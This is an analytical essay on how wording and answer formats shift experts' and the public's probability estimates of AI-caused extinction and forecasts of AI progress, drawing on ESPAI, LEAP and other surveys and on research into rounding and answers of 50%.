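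Other formats are also worth testing. Morris suggests asking people only whether a risk is higher or lower than that of a familiar event, such as a lightning strike, a technique psychologists use to measure sensations. Stan Pinsent, commenting on that post, proposed asking first for an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a more exact figure. This would make small probabilities easier to give without requiring people to know how likely a lightning strike is. However, the range of options could itself suggest which answers are sensible.

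Pinsent also argued that the likely direction of the error should be a priority. He reasoned that people seldom think about probabilities as small as 0.000001%, so they are much more likely to write 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the other way round. If he is right, expert estimates of the smallest risks are mostly too high. This is a hunch, but researchers could test it fairly easily on known risks.

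The simulated worlds in the institute's plans would be a closer match for extinction, which lacks the long statistical record that deaths from stings have. A researcher could program a model society in which a chain of accidents ends in collapse in 1 of every 100,000 runs. Forecasters would study how the model works, read a few of its histories in which no collapse occurred, and then estimate the probability of one. They would have to reason from causes, as they do about AI, but the researcher could check their answers. Karger and colleagues had a similar idea for training, using some models that stay close to long-term trends and others that allow explosive change. They also warned that a century of research shows how hard it is to transfer skills from one subject to another, even when the two seem similar.

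## Do AI researchers' extinction estimates change with the wording?

AI Impacts has tested how wording affects experts' extinction estimates, though nobody seems to have tested the effect of answer format. Its survey, ESPAI, has three versions of the direct question about extinction. The general version asks for the probability of future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the ...". The loss-of-control version replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version adds "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

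The general and loss-of-control versions date from 2022. Until then, ESPAI asked only about outcomes that were "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". That label could cover many disasters milder than extinction (Grace 2023, *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*), so the team added questions that named extinction or something equally severe. It added the 100-year version in 2023.

Because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, any difference beyond chance comes from the wording. Nobody saw more than one version. In 2023 about half the respondents received the general version and about a quarter received each of the others. Grace and colleagues report these results:

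| Version | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The 100-year version covers a shorter period than the general one, so it makes sense that its answers had the same median and a slightly lower mean.

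In both years, the median estimate for extinction through loss of control was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, and the mean was higher too. These estimates are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is one part of the general risk and so cannot be more probable. If humanity dies out because it cannot control advanced AI, then advances in AI have caused its extinction, since those systems would not exist without them. The general question also covers other routes, such as terrorists using an obedient AI to design a virus.

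The loss-of-control version describes a narrower event, so respondents should have given it a lower probability, unless they thought loss of control was the only danger. The effect of the wording must therefore be larger than the gap between the answers. How much larger depends on how much of the risk they attributed to other causes.

### Has the estimate really doubled?

In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) called the higher median in the 2022 results weird. She suggested that it "might just be because different people got these questions", and noted that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

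The 2023 data support her point about the divide. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, so the median is usually 5% or 10%. According to Grace and colleagues, 51% of the loss-of-control group gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% of the general group. The median answer was therefore narrowly within the range of 10% or more in the first group and narrowly below it in the second. If ten more of the 661 people in the loss-of-control group had answered below 10%, that group's median would also have fallen below 10%.

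The four-point difference appears as a doubling of the median, but the medians don't show a slightly larger difference between the 100-year and general groups. In the 100-year group, 41% gave at least 10%, six percentage points fewer than in the general group, yet both medians are 5%.

Her other point, that different people answered each version, means we can't simply call the respondents irrational. People commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination of conditions more likely than one of those conditions alone. No ESPAI respondent could commit this fallacy, because each saw only one version. Perhaps the people who received the loss-of-control version just happened to be more worried.

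Grace and colleagues do not report a significance test for the difference between the two wordings, but their means and standard deviations are enough for a rough one. In 2022, when only 311 people answered the two versions, the means differed by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 10.2, so chance could explain the gap. In 2023, with 1,982 people, the difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from about 0.9 to 5.5. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up in fewer than 1 in 100 surveys.

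The evidence is weaker for the share of people answering at least 10%, where chance alone would produce a four-point gap about 6 or 7 times in 100.

The means differ more clearly because more people gave very high answers to the loss-of-control version. The middle half of the loss-of-control answers spanned 29 percentage points, compared with 19 for the general version. So a quarter of the loss-of-control group answered 29% or more, whereas the top quarter of the general group began at 24% or lower.

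The wording probably affected AI researchers' answers, but it raised the mean by only about a fifth, and the doubling of the median exaggerates the change. The public's estimates changed far more, but they dropped after people saw a new answer format and a list of rare events rather than new wording.

In its FAQ, AI Impacts defends its headline result by pointing to the overlap between versions of the question. If some researchers put at least 5% on extinction within 100 years, and others put at least 5% on a more specific cause, then researchers as a whole must put at least 5% on the general risk. By the same logic, a median of 10% for loss of control implies at least 10% for the general risk, but the people asked about the general risk gave a median of 5%. The argument works for the lowest median, which is how AI Impacts uses it, because every version supports a figure of at least 5% unless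 typing a percentage inflated the answers to all of them.

### Did respondents picture the same event?

The rule about parts and wholes applies only if respondents read the questions as AI Impacts intended. Some may have read the loss-of-control version as "If humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?" A researcher who sees a 20% chance of losing control, and a 25% chance of extinction if that happens, should answer 5% on the intended reading and 25% on the other, though the opinion is the same. This misreading would also help explain the extra high answers.

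Respondents may also have disagreed about what counts as a cause. After a car crash, people tend to blame the driver's loss of control and not advances in engine design, even though those advances made the car's speed possible. A researcher might likewise blame a future disaster on careless companies and leave it out of an estimate of the risk from "AI advances".

The cause named in the loss-of-control version also overlaps somewhat with the outcome. Both versions include "permanent and severe disempowerment", and humans who cannot control their most powerful machines are already partly disempowered. Respondents may have thought of disempowerment when reading the loss-of-control version, but mainly of everyone dying when reading the general version.

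Or the general version may not have reminded people of loss of control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. A specialist in image recognition who reads "future AI advances" may think of job losses and autonomous weapons, and give a low figure. Naming loss of control in the question prompts the specialist to consider it too. In that case, the 5% understates what the researcher would believe after a little more thought, and the 10% may be closer.

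AI Impacts tried to catch misunderstandings by having test respondents think aloud as they answered, but a handful of interviews can miss some ambiguities. A better check would be to show each person both versions and ask for an explanation if their loss-of-control answer was higher. People who had read that version as a conditional would say so. Those who had forgotten about loss of control would raise their general estimate, and those swayed by a vivid phrase would probably lower their loss-of-control estimate.

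Small changes of wording in a summary can confuse readers. In announcing the 2022 results, Grace called one risk "x-risk" (short for existential risk) and the other "extinction". One reader commented that they had at first thought it natural for the x-risk figure to be higher, because existential risk is the broader category, but then read the full questions and saw that both covered the same outcomes.

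ESPAI has no question about extinction alone. In the FAQ, Grace lists this among the survey's main weaknesses. She says it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some evidence suggests the share is low, since respondents' written comments mention other disasters and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. A headline of "5% chance of extinction" may therefore overstate respondents' estimates of extinction risk.

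### Two surveys of AI safety researchers

Two surveys of people who study AI risk for a living, both published in 2021, appear to contain the same kind of inconsistency, even though these respondents might be expected to read such questions more carefully. Neither survey assigned wordings at random.

Rob Bensinger wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and got 44 replies. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff are unusually pessimistic about AI. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been. The median answer was 20% when the stated cause was too little technical safety research, and 30% when it was AI systems failing to do what the people deploying them intended.

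Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed 135 researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). They asked about any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, including catastrophes caused by deliberate misuse, wars made worse by AI, or systems with the wrong goals. The median estimate was about 10%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. So the question that covered more causes received an estimate only a half or a third as high.

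One possible reason is that different people answered. Among respondents who named their employer, 19% in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 2% in the other. The MIRI respondents gave a median of 70% for AI systems failing to do what was intended. But leaving out MIRI staff and everyone who named no employer only reduces the overall median from 30% to 26%, still well above 10%. The two surveys also went to different sets of organisations, and with 44 replies a few unusual respondents can change the result.

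Respondents also knew that the survey came from Bensinger, who had recently argued on a public forum that most safety researchers put the risk above 10%. He acknowledged that respondents who had followed the discussion might have adjusted their answers towards his view, or wanted to please him. Clarke and his colleagues apparently had no such well-known position, judging by the discussion of their survey. This explanation is hard to test because nobody sent the same questions under a different name.

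The answer formats also differed. Bensinger let people type any probability. The other survey offered a list that began at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. Bensinger suspected that having so many low options made low answers look normal, though he doubted that listing them first had much effect. The forensic clinicians also gave lower answers on scales with many low options, which is consistent with his suspicion.

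The questions are also hard to rank by breadth. Bensinger's questions named narrower causes, but "drastically worse than it could have been" may describe a wider range of outcomes than "existential catastrophe". He would have counted the loss of a tenth of humanity's potential as drastically worse, while others in the discussion thought that most of it had to be lost. One respondent was unsure whether to include a future far better than the present but well short of what was possible, and gave 20% as a compromise. If Bensinger's outcomes were broader, his higher medians are consistent with the rules of probability.

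The other survey's definition was also unclear about which cases it covered. A reader pointed out that it technically included a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI could have prevented if someone had built one in time. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so, and a respondent remembered being unsure how to count them.

The two surveys differ in so many ways that the gap between their results is weak evidence about the effect of wording. Comments from Bensinger's respondents are more useful, because some explained how their answers depended on their reading of the question. One person gave 50% for AI systems failing to do what was intended, but said the answer would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another gave 56%, and said it would be 38% if the question were taken literally. These people had studied the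 subject, and their opinions were the same under both readings, but their estimates changed by factors of about 3.3 and 1.5.

Clarke and his colleagues also asked their respondents to suppose that AI had caused a catastrophe and to divide the probability among possible explanations. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to three scenarios in which AI systems with the wrong goals take control of the future. If ESPAI's respondents divided the risk in the same way, their mean for loss of control should have been about 8%, half of the 16.2% they gave for AI in general, but it was 19.4%. On that assumption, the wording more than doubled the mean, although AI researchers may well think about the causes differently from the safety specialists Clarke surveyed.

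### Does asking about extinction promote the idea?

Some AI researchers object to the subject of the questions as well as their wording. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that asking for a probability of extinction inherently promotes the belief that AI threatens human existence. He declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He also complained that some of them tell respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen.

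Grace told Scientific American that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that someone should run at least one survey on it. According to the FAQ, people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax if true. Even rough guesses from researchers can show that this assumption is false.

Dietterich is right in principle that telling respondents to assume such machines will exist can raise their estimates. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of such machines ever existing, and a 10% chance that they would wipe out humanity if they did, should answer 10% with that assumption and about 5% without it. But the assumption is in the question that lists five possible outcomes. The direct questions don't include it, and their medians were just as high or higher.

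Van Erven's objection is harder to reconcile with the results, because the loss-of-control version names a mechanism, if only in outline, and produced the highest estimates. A more specific question may well be a better one, but there is no reason to expect it to produce more cautious answers.

Comparing the three versions can't show whether merely mentioning extinction raises estimates, because all three mention it. ESPAI allows a partial test. A random half of the 2023 respondents rated eleven concerns, including misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. If thinking about ordinary problems first makes extinction seem less likely, their estimates should be lower than those of the other half. AI Impacts has published the anonymized data, so others could make this comparison. The test would be imperfect, because one of the eleven concerns was a powerful AI system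 with badly chosen goals causing a catastrophe.

Part of the objection is to how the results were publicized, which changing the question would not fix. Headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. They left out disempowerment and presented the median of a very wide range of answers as a shared opinion.

### Letting researchers name their own concerns

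An open question doesn't suggest extinction to respondents, who write down whatever worries them. O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) at University College London surveyed AI researchers this way. According to AI Impacts, their survey was 53% larger than the 2023 ESPAI, with about 4,250 respondents, but only 4% of those invited replied, compared with 15% for ESPAI. Grace, who made the comparison for AI Impacts, was defending ESPAI, her own survey. Still, a low response rate matters a good deal for an open question, since people with a particular grievance about AI may be keener to write about it.

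The share of researchers who mention extinction without prompting shows how readily it comes to mind, but very little about how likely they think it is. In answer to an open question, someone who is certain that AI will spread false information may well write only about that, whether they put the chance of extinction at 5% or one in a million.

ESPAI's ratings of concern have a similar limitation. In 2023, 86% of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario on the list. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario might worry people because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and their data don't distinguish between these reasons. Only 115 of the 1,345 people who saw the list added a concern of their own, which suggests that a list strongly influences which worries a survey records.

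Agree-or-disagree questions don't ask for a number, but each respondent has to interpret a word such as "plausible". In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, cited by Grace and colleagues, 36% of 327 computational linguistics researchers agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That is close to the 41% of ESPAI respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. Many researchers may call a risk "plausible" only if it is at least about 10%. If so, those who disagreed could still have put the risk at 5%. The two surveys asked different people about different events, so the similarity may also be a coincidence.

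A survey could combine the approaches by asking a random half of its respondents to name their main concerns before everyone estimates the probability of extinction. If that half gave much lower percentages, the usual practice of asking about extinction without any context would be making it seem more likely. Researchers could also compare respondents who had named extinction themselves with those who hadn't. If the second group still gave a median of 5%, not mentioning extinction wouldn't mean that someone considers it negligible.

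## How much does wording move experts' forecasts of AI progress?

ESPAI's extinction wordings shifted AI researchers' mean estimate by about a fifth. In a larger experiment on the same people, AI Impacts gave random groups different versions of the survey's many questions about when AI will be able to do something. In 2023, 1,714 researchers forecast when machines would be able to do every task, and 774 forecast the same for every occupation.

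Experts' forecasts of AI progress show how stable their numbers are when the question changes. These forecasts are mostly dates and mid-range probabilities, so if they still shift, trouble with tiny probabilities can't be the reason.

### Every task or every occupation?

AI Impacts defines *high-level machine intelligence* as machines that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* means machines could do the same for every occupation. In both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to consider what is feasible, not what employers will adopt.

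Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The 2016 figures in the table come from Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

| Survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
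| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is a set of tasks, or one large task, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, and it could come earlier because many things people do aren't part of any occupation. Yet experts' forecasts in all three surveys put full automation decades later.

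The 69-year gap is much larger than other differences in the data. The forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than the rest.

The 2023 forecasts for tasks, 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, both fit a constant chance of about 2.8% a year. The forecasts for occupations, 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, both fit a constant chance of about 0.74% a year. Asking about occupations instead of tasks thus cut the implied yearly chance to about a quarter.

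The two questions may not be equivalent. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know what causes it, but they list several differences between the questions that might matter. Respondents are told to assume that science continues without major disruption only in the question about tasks, so someone who fears a world war or a ban on research could reasonably give a later date for occupations.

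That fear can't explain the whole gap. Suppose the forecast for tasks follows the constant yearly chance above, and a disruption would stop progress for good. Respondents would then have to put the chance of such a disruption at about 46% to push the 50% date from 2047 to 2116. That would move the 10% date only from 2027 to about 2030, but the survey's 10% date was 2037.

The questions that came first are a more promising explanation. Before forecasting full automation of labor, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last automated. They most often suggested computing and mathematical jobs, followed by scientific ones. A researcher who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than one who has read only the words "every task".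 If so, the earlier questions caused most of the shift, rather than the word "occupation". AI Impacts could test this by asking half the people who answer about tasks the same questions first.

Respondents may also have interpreted the words differently. Grace and colleagues suggest that "occupations" may bring physical work to mind more than "tasks" does, or that some people forecast when employers would actually replace workers, despite the instruction. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the main LEAP report, has also argued that automating all tasks differs from automating all occupations.

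These explanations make it harder to accuse the researchers of contradicting themselves, and they mean that the 69-year gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of changing one word. But the published dates are still just as hard to use. A reader who wants to know when experts expect machines to match people at everything will find either 2047 or 2116, depending on a choice of wording that few would have expected to matter.

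Between 2022 and 2023, answers to the two questions changed similarly. The expected wait, counted from the year of each survey, fell by about 35% for both tasks and occupations. But from 2016 to 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier while the date for occupations moved 26 years later. Repeating the same question therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable trend.

### Asking for a probability or for a year

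ESPAI's second experiment keeps the event the same and changes which quantity respondents estimate. In the *fixed-year* form, they are given a date and estimate the probability that AI will reach a milestone by then. In the *fixed-probability* form, they are given a probability and estimate how many years it will take for the chance that AI has reached the milestone to get that high.

Suppose a researcher sees a 10% chance of some milestone by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2080. A survey can fix the year and ask, "What is the probability by 2045?", or fix the probability and ask, "By what year is it 50% likely?" The researcher should answer 50% to the first question and 2045 to the second, because both answers express the same belief. If the researcher gives only 30% for 2045, the answer to the second question must be later than 2045 to be consistent.

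In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that researchers' answers differed between the forms on every forecasting question and in their pilot studies. The fixed-year form produced later dates, and has done so in each wave since.

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked half the respondents for probabilities at fixed years and the other half for years at fixed probabilities, keeping each respondent on the same form throughout. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence in 34 years, or by 2057. The second group's implied 17 years, or 2040. AI Impacts combined the two groups to get its headline date of 2047. Using only one form would have made that date ten years later or seven years earlier.

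Nobody has established why this happens. The fixed-probability form may lead people to give earlier dates, because asking for the year of 90% probability suggests that such a year exists. In the fixed-year form, people may hesitate to give a high probability for any date they can imagine living to see.

Some respondents also misunderstood what they had to fill in. In all, 196 gave lower probabilities for later dates, which is impossible because anything that happens by 2033 has also happened by 2043. Seven of them gave answers that added up to 100%, as if dividing the probability among the dates. Others typed a calendar year instead of a number of years. These errors show that people who work with probability professionally can misread a question about it, but they don't explain the gap between the forms, because AI Impacts removed the impossible answers and converted the calendar years.

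Some of the shift could come from how the responses were analysed. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting a curve to each response and then combining the curves both require judgement. This matters most for dates far in the future. People who answered the fixed-year question about occupations gave no probability for any date after 2073, so their contribution to the 2116 figure depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond that year. The contrast between 17 and 34 years is more reliable, because both fall within the 40 years that the fixed-year question covered.

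Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. Unlike extinction forecasts, forecasts of AI progress can be scored against what happens. The 2023 survey asked about 39 narrower tasks in both forms, and researchers expected AI to manage most of them within ten years. But if AI reaches most milestones sooner than both groups expected, the fixed-probability form will look better because its dates are earlier, even if the fixed-year form reflected researchers' beliefs more accurately.

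### The same test on researchers and the public

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used both forms with AI researchers and ordinary people, which allows a rough comparison of the two groups. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 researchers, drawn from the list of authors that AI Impacts had compiled, and 825 adults chosen to represent the US public. They asked when an AI system would first have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. Each person answered in one form, and these are the medians of their own forecasts:

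| Question | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that such a system existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year of 10% probability | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year of 50% probability | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year of 90% probability | 2100 | 2075 |

Forecasts from the two forms differ most clearly at the end of the century. Researchers who gave probabilities put the chance at 70% by 2100, while those who gave years named 2100 as the date of 90% probability, a gap of 20 percentage points. Members of the public who gave probabilities put the chance at 60% by 2100, while those who gave years reached 90% by 2075, a gap of at least 30 points. As in ESPAI, people predicted faster progress when they named years, and the effect looks somewhat larger among the public.

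Much of that difference may arise because the fixed-probability form didn't let anyone answer "never". When Dreksler and colleagues asked separately how likely AI was never to have subjective experience, the median answer was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public. Someone who sees a 25% chance of "never" can't believe that the probability will ever reach 90%, so any year they enter for 90% misstates their view.

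Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the forms in the dates at which the curves reached 50%. Their test pooled researchers with the public, so it can't show whether one group was more sensitive to the form. The test also compared the order of people's dates, which gives little weight to a few extremely late ones. ESPAI averaged whole curves, which gives people with such late dates more influence. That may be one reason why ESPAI found a doubling and this survey did not find a significant difference.

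Both groups seem susceptible to the effect, and the difference between them is nothing like what we would see if expertise removed it. This is also a hard test of expertise, because knowing how to train an AI system gives a researcher little insight into whether the system feels anything.

### Three scenarios and a misreported probability

A different problem arose in 2025, when a question in LEAP's first survey described three possible levels of AI ability at the end of 2030 but offered no option below the lowest, "slow". In the "slow" scenario, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student, handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and load a dishwasher in some homes. The "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios describe more capable AI.

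Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, argued that the survey's slowest scenario could anchor the answers. If that scenario already includes useful household robots, respondents may take them as the least they should expect. Bouchard pointed out that forecasters on the website Metaculus didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. The comparison is loose, because the Metaculus question has more detailed requirements, but it shows that the slowest scenario was open to dispute.

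Murphy replied that respondents had to choose the scenario that *best matched* reality, so anyone expecting less progress could still pick "slow", and that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. More scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and other questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Some panellists thought that AI had already reached the "slow" scenario.

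Another commenter, Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, argued that the answers themselves counted against a large effect. The average expert gave 28% to "slow", which suggested that most didn't find it a wildly ambitious minimum. Bouchard answered that a figure of 95% could equally have been taken as proof that the wording hadn't misled respondents. Bouchard is right that a result isn't evidence against bias if any other result could have been read the same way, but by the same reasoning the answers can't show that the scenarios anchored anyone.

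The more serious mistake was to report 23% as the chance of rapid progress, when it was a forecast of the share of the panel that would choose "rapid". The critic titotal explained why that share can differ from the probability of rapid progress.

Suppose an expert sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share choosing "rapid" is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. This is the best answer under squared-error scoring, which the institute used. If the penalty were the plain distance from the true share, the best answer would be 10%. Neither answer matches the expert's 20% probability of rapid progress. On the same assumptions about the panel, the reported share of 23% would correspond to a probability of about 16%.

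Probably few panellists did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, and David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said afterwards that he had misunderstood it. The published 23% probably mixes, in unknown proportions, forecasts of a vote with direct estimates of the chance of rapid progress.

The institute corrected its wording but defended the design, arguing that a forecast of the panel's vote can be scored in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "really" rapid. Karger added that a panellist who will call any future rapid can still usefully forecast what colleagues will say. He also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, which rested on several kinds of evidence. titotal accepted that the other results stood and proposed asking experts for both their own probability and a forecast of the vote.

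Later surveys have moved partly in that direction. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used three scenarios very similar to LEAP's and asked each person for their own probability of each one. Economists gave slow progress 38.6% on average, compared with a 28% share in LEAP, and gave moderate or rapid progress the other 61.4%. Different people answered the two surveys, so the change of question may not explain any of the difference.

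In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute split a question about artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, into two parts. Panellists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that it existed. They then gave a year, assuming that this happened. Experts who doubted that it would happen could say so in the first part, which the survey on subjective experience didn't allow. But the headline year is easy to misread, because it assumes that the event happens. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen and, assuming it did, a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050. Multiplying the two gives a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall probability doesn't reach 50% until about 2057.

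Murphy said in November 2025 that LEAP would include experiments on framing and on how it collects answers, and that the institute would share the results. The institute does not appear to have published any yet, and without them nobody can tell how much the choice of scenarios affected the panel's answers.

### From dates to extinction

These experiments make it less likely that knowing about AI keeps experts' forecasts steady when the wording changes. The researchers who gave ESPAI its extinction estimates also gave dates decades apart when AI Impacts changed the question. But when AI Impacts added an example about bias to its definition of AI safety research in 2023, researchers' views on how much priority such research deserves stayed the same.

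Wording that changes a forecast of AI progress can also change an estimate of extinction by a given date. Suppose a researcher believes that machines able to do all human work would bring a 5% risk of extinction soon after they arrive, and that the danger comes only from such machines. Extending the two constant yearly chances to 2100 gives an 89% chance that the machines arrive by then under the wording about tasks, and 44% under the wording about occupations. The researcher's estimate of extinction by 2100 would then be about 4.4% with the tasks wording and 2.2% with the occupations wording.

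The confusion over LEAP's scenarios would matter less for estimates of catastrophic risk. In its later survey on major risks, the Forecasting Research Institute told forecasters to consider specific scenarios of AI progress when answering many of the questions. Suppose an expert puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Averaging those figures with a 26% weight on rapid progress instead of the correct 20%, and the remaining weight on slow progress, would give about 2.0% instead of 1.8%.

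The size of these effects can't be carried over to estimates of extinction risk. A 50% forecast can at most double when the question is reworded, but an extinction estimate of 0.001% could be a thousand times higher in another format and still be only 1%. The timeline experiments also never replaced percentages with odds or showed anyone a list of rare accidents, the two changes after which the public's extinction estimates fell sharply.

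## Do experts use 50%, zero and round numbers to mean something else?

Zeros and round numbers, like answers of 50%, are hard to interpret. A zero may mean "impossible" or "too small to bother with", and a 5% may be exact or heavily rounded. The experiments on wording and dates can't separate these meanings because they compare groups of answers and treat each number as literal.

### Writing 50% for "I don't know"

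By the late 1990s, several surveys had found suspiciously many answers of 50% to questions about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this "blip" to open-ended questions, which asked respondents to come up with their own number. It disappeared when respondents answered on a scale that listed the possible answers. Being asked for a number without such a scale seems to bring the phrase "fifty-fifty" to mind, and some people then write 50%.

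In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared three answer formats in a representative sample of the Dutch population. They asked people how likely they were to die, catch flu or experience other health events, and randomly assigned them to answer in an empty box, on a line from 0% to 100%, or on the same line with a magnifier that opened when clicked. Both lines produced fewer answers of 50% than the box did, and also fewer of 0% and 100%, especially among people who were poor with numbers.

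In an earlier study by the same two researchers, *Measuring risk perceptions* (2012), 1,020 people estimated their chances of living or dying over the next ten years, then said whether the number was a good estimate or they didn't know. People who had answered 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know. The estimates from people who said they didn't know were also less closely related to their age and illnesses, so they were poorer guides to the actual risk.

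*Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2000) found more answers of 50% among children, less educated adults and people with weaker number skills, which suggests that AI researchers should give few. But it also found more of them when an event felt beyond people's control, and when the question concerned one individual instead of a percentage of a population. Extinction has both features. A survey about smoking can ask what percentage of smokers will die from it, but a question about extinction has to concern a single case because there is only one humanity.

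### How exact is a round number?

Most people also round their probabilities, and some round much more than others. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, studied this in the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans. They proposed treating each answer as a range and using the person's other answers to judge how wide that range should be. A "10%" from someone who answers every question in multiples of ten could mean anything from 5% to 15%, while a "10%" from someone who has also answered 3% and 12% is probably close to exact. People may round to keep things simple, or to show that they have only a rough idea.

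Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, extended the work to seven waves of the same survey. About half the respondents gave finer answers near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5% did the reverse. That is mildly reassuring for extinction estimates, most of which are near 0%. But the share of respondents who answered exactly 50% varied widely by question, from 5% when asked whether they would leave any inheritance to 23% when asked about the chance of an economic depression in the United States within ten years. Some of that 23% may have meant it, but people probably also say 50% to express uncertainty about a national disaster that nobody can control or easily predict.

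Ordinary rounding can't turn a tiny probability into a large estimate. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and rounds to the nearest 5% will write zero. If the typical AI researcher rounds to the nearest 5%, an answer of 5% covers beliefs from 2.5% to 7.5%, a threefold range that is far smaller than the public's drop from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

Rounding up to avoid zero could distort estimates much more. A researcher who believes the risk is one in a million, but thinks "0%" sounds reckless, may write 1% as the smallest respectable number, which would multiply the estimate by 10,000. An excess of answers at exactly 1% would be consistent with this, though many people may simply believe the risk is 1%.

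### Signs of these habits among experts

Psychologists have thought that experts might overuse 50% too. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, devised two ways to estimate how many 50% answers would have disappeared if respondents had used a numbered scale, and to spread the excess over other values. They applied both to judgments from experts in groundwater pollution and in bioremediation, the use of living organisms to clean up pollution. Applying these corrections doesn't prove that the experts overused 50%.

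But people who know a subject don't necessarily answer 50% when there is little evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an October 2005 survey in which researchers asked public health experts how likely the H5N1 avian flu virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. This too was a one-off event with an unknown probability. The experts mostly answered around 10%, with a minority higher. Technology experts gave higher figures, possibly because they had noticed how worried the health experts were and assumed the probability must be high.

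One ESPAI question asked AI researchers how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half as much of some input, such as funding or researchers' effort. Grace and colleagues received many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected and suspected that some respondents had misunderstood. This suggests that AI researchers' extreme answers aren't always carefully considered, although the question didn't ask for probabilities.

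The team's data cleaning could also hide what people meant. The analysts recorded "<20" as 20. By the same rule, "<1" becomes 1, so a researcher who meant "almost nothing" is recorded as believing 1%. Probably few people typed such answers, since the form asked for a number.

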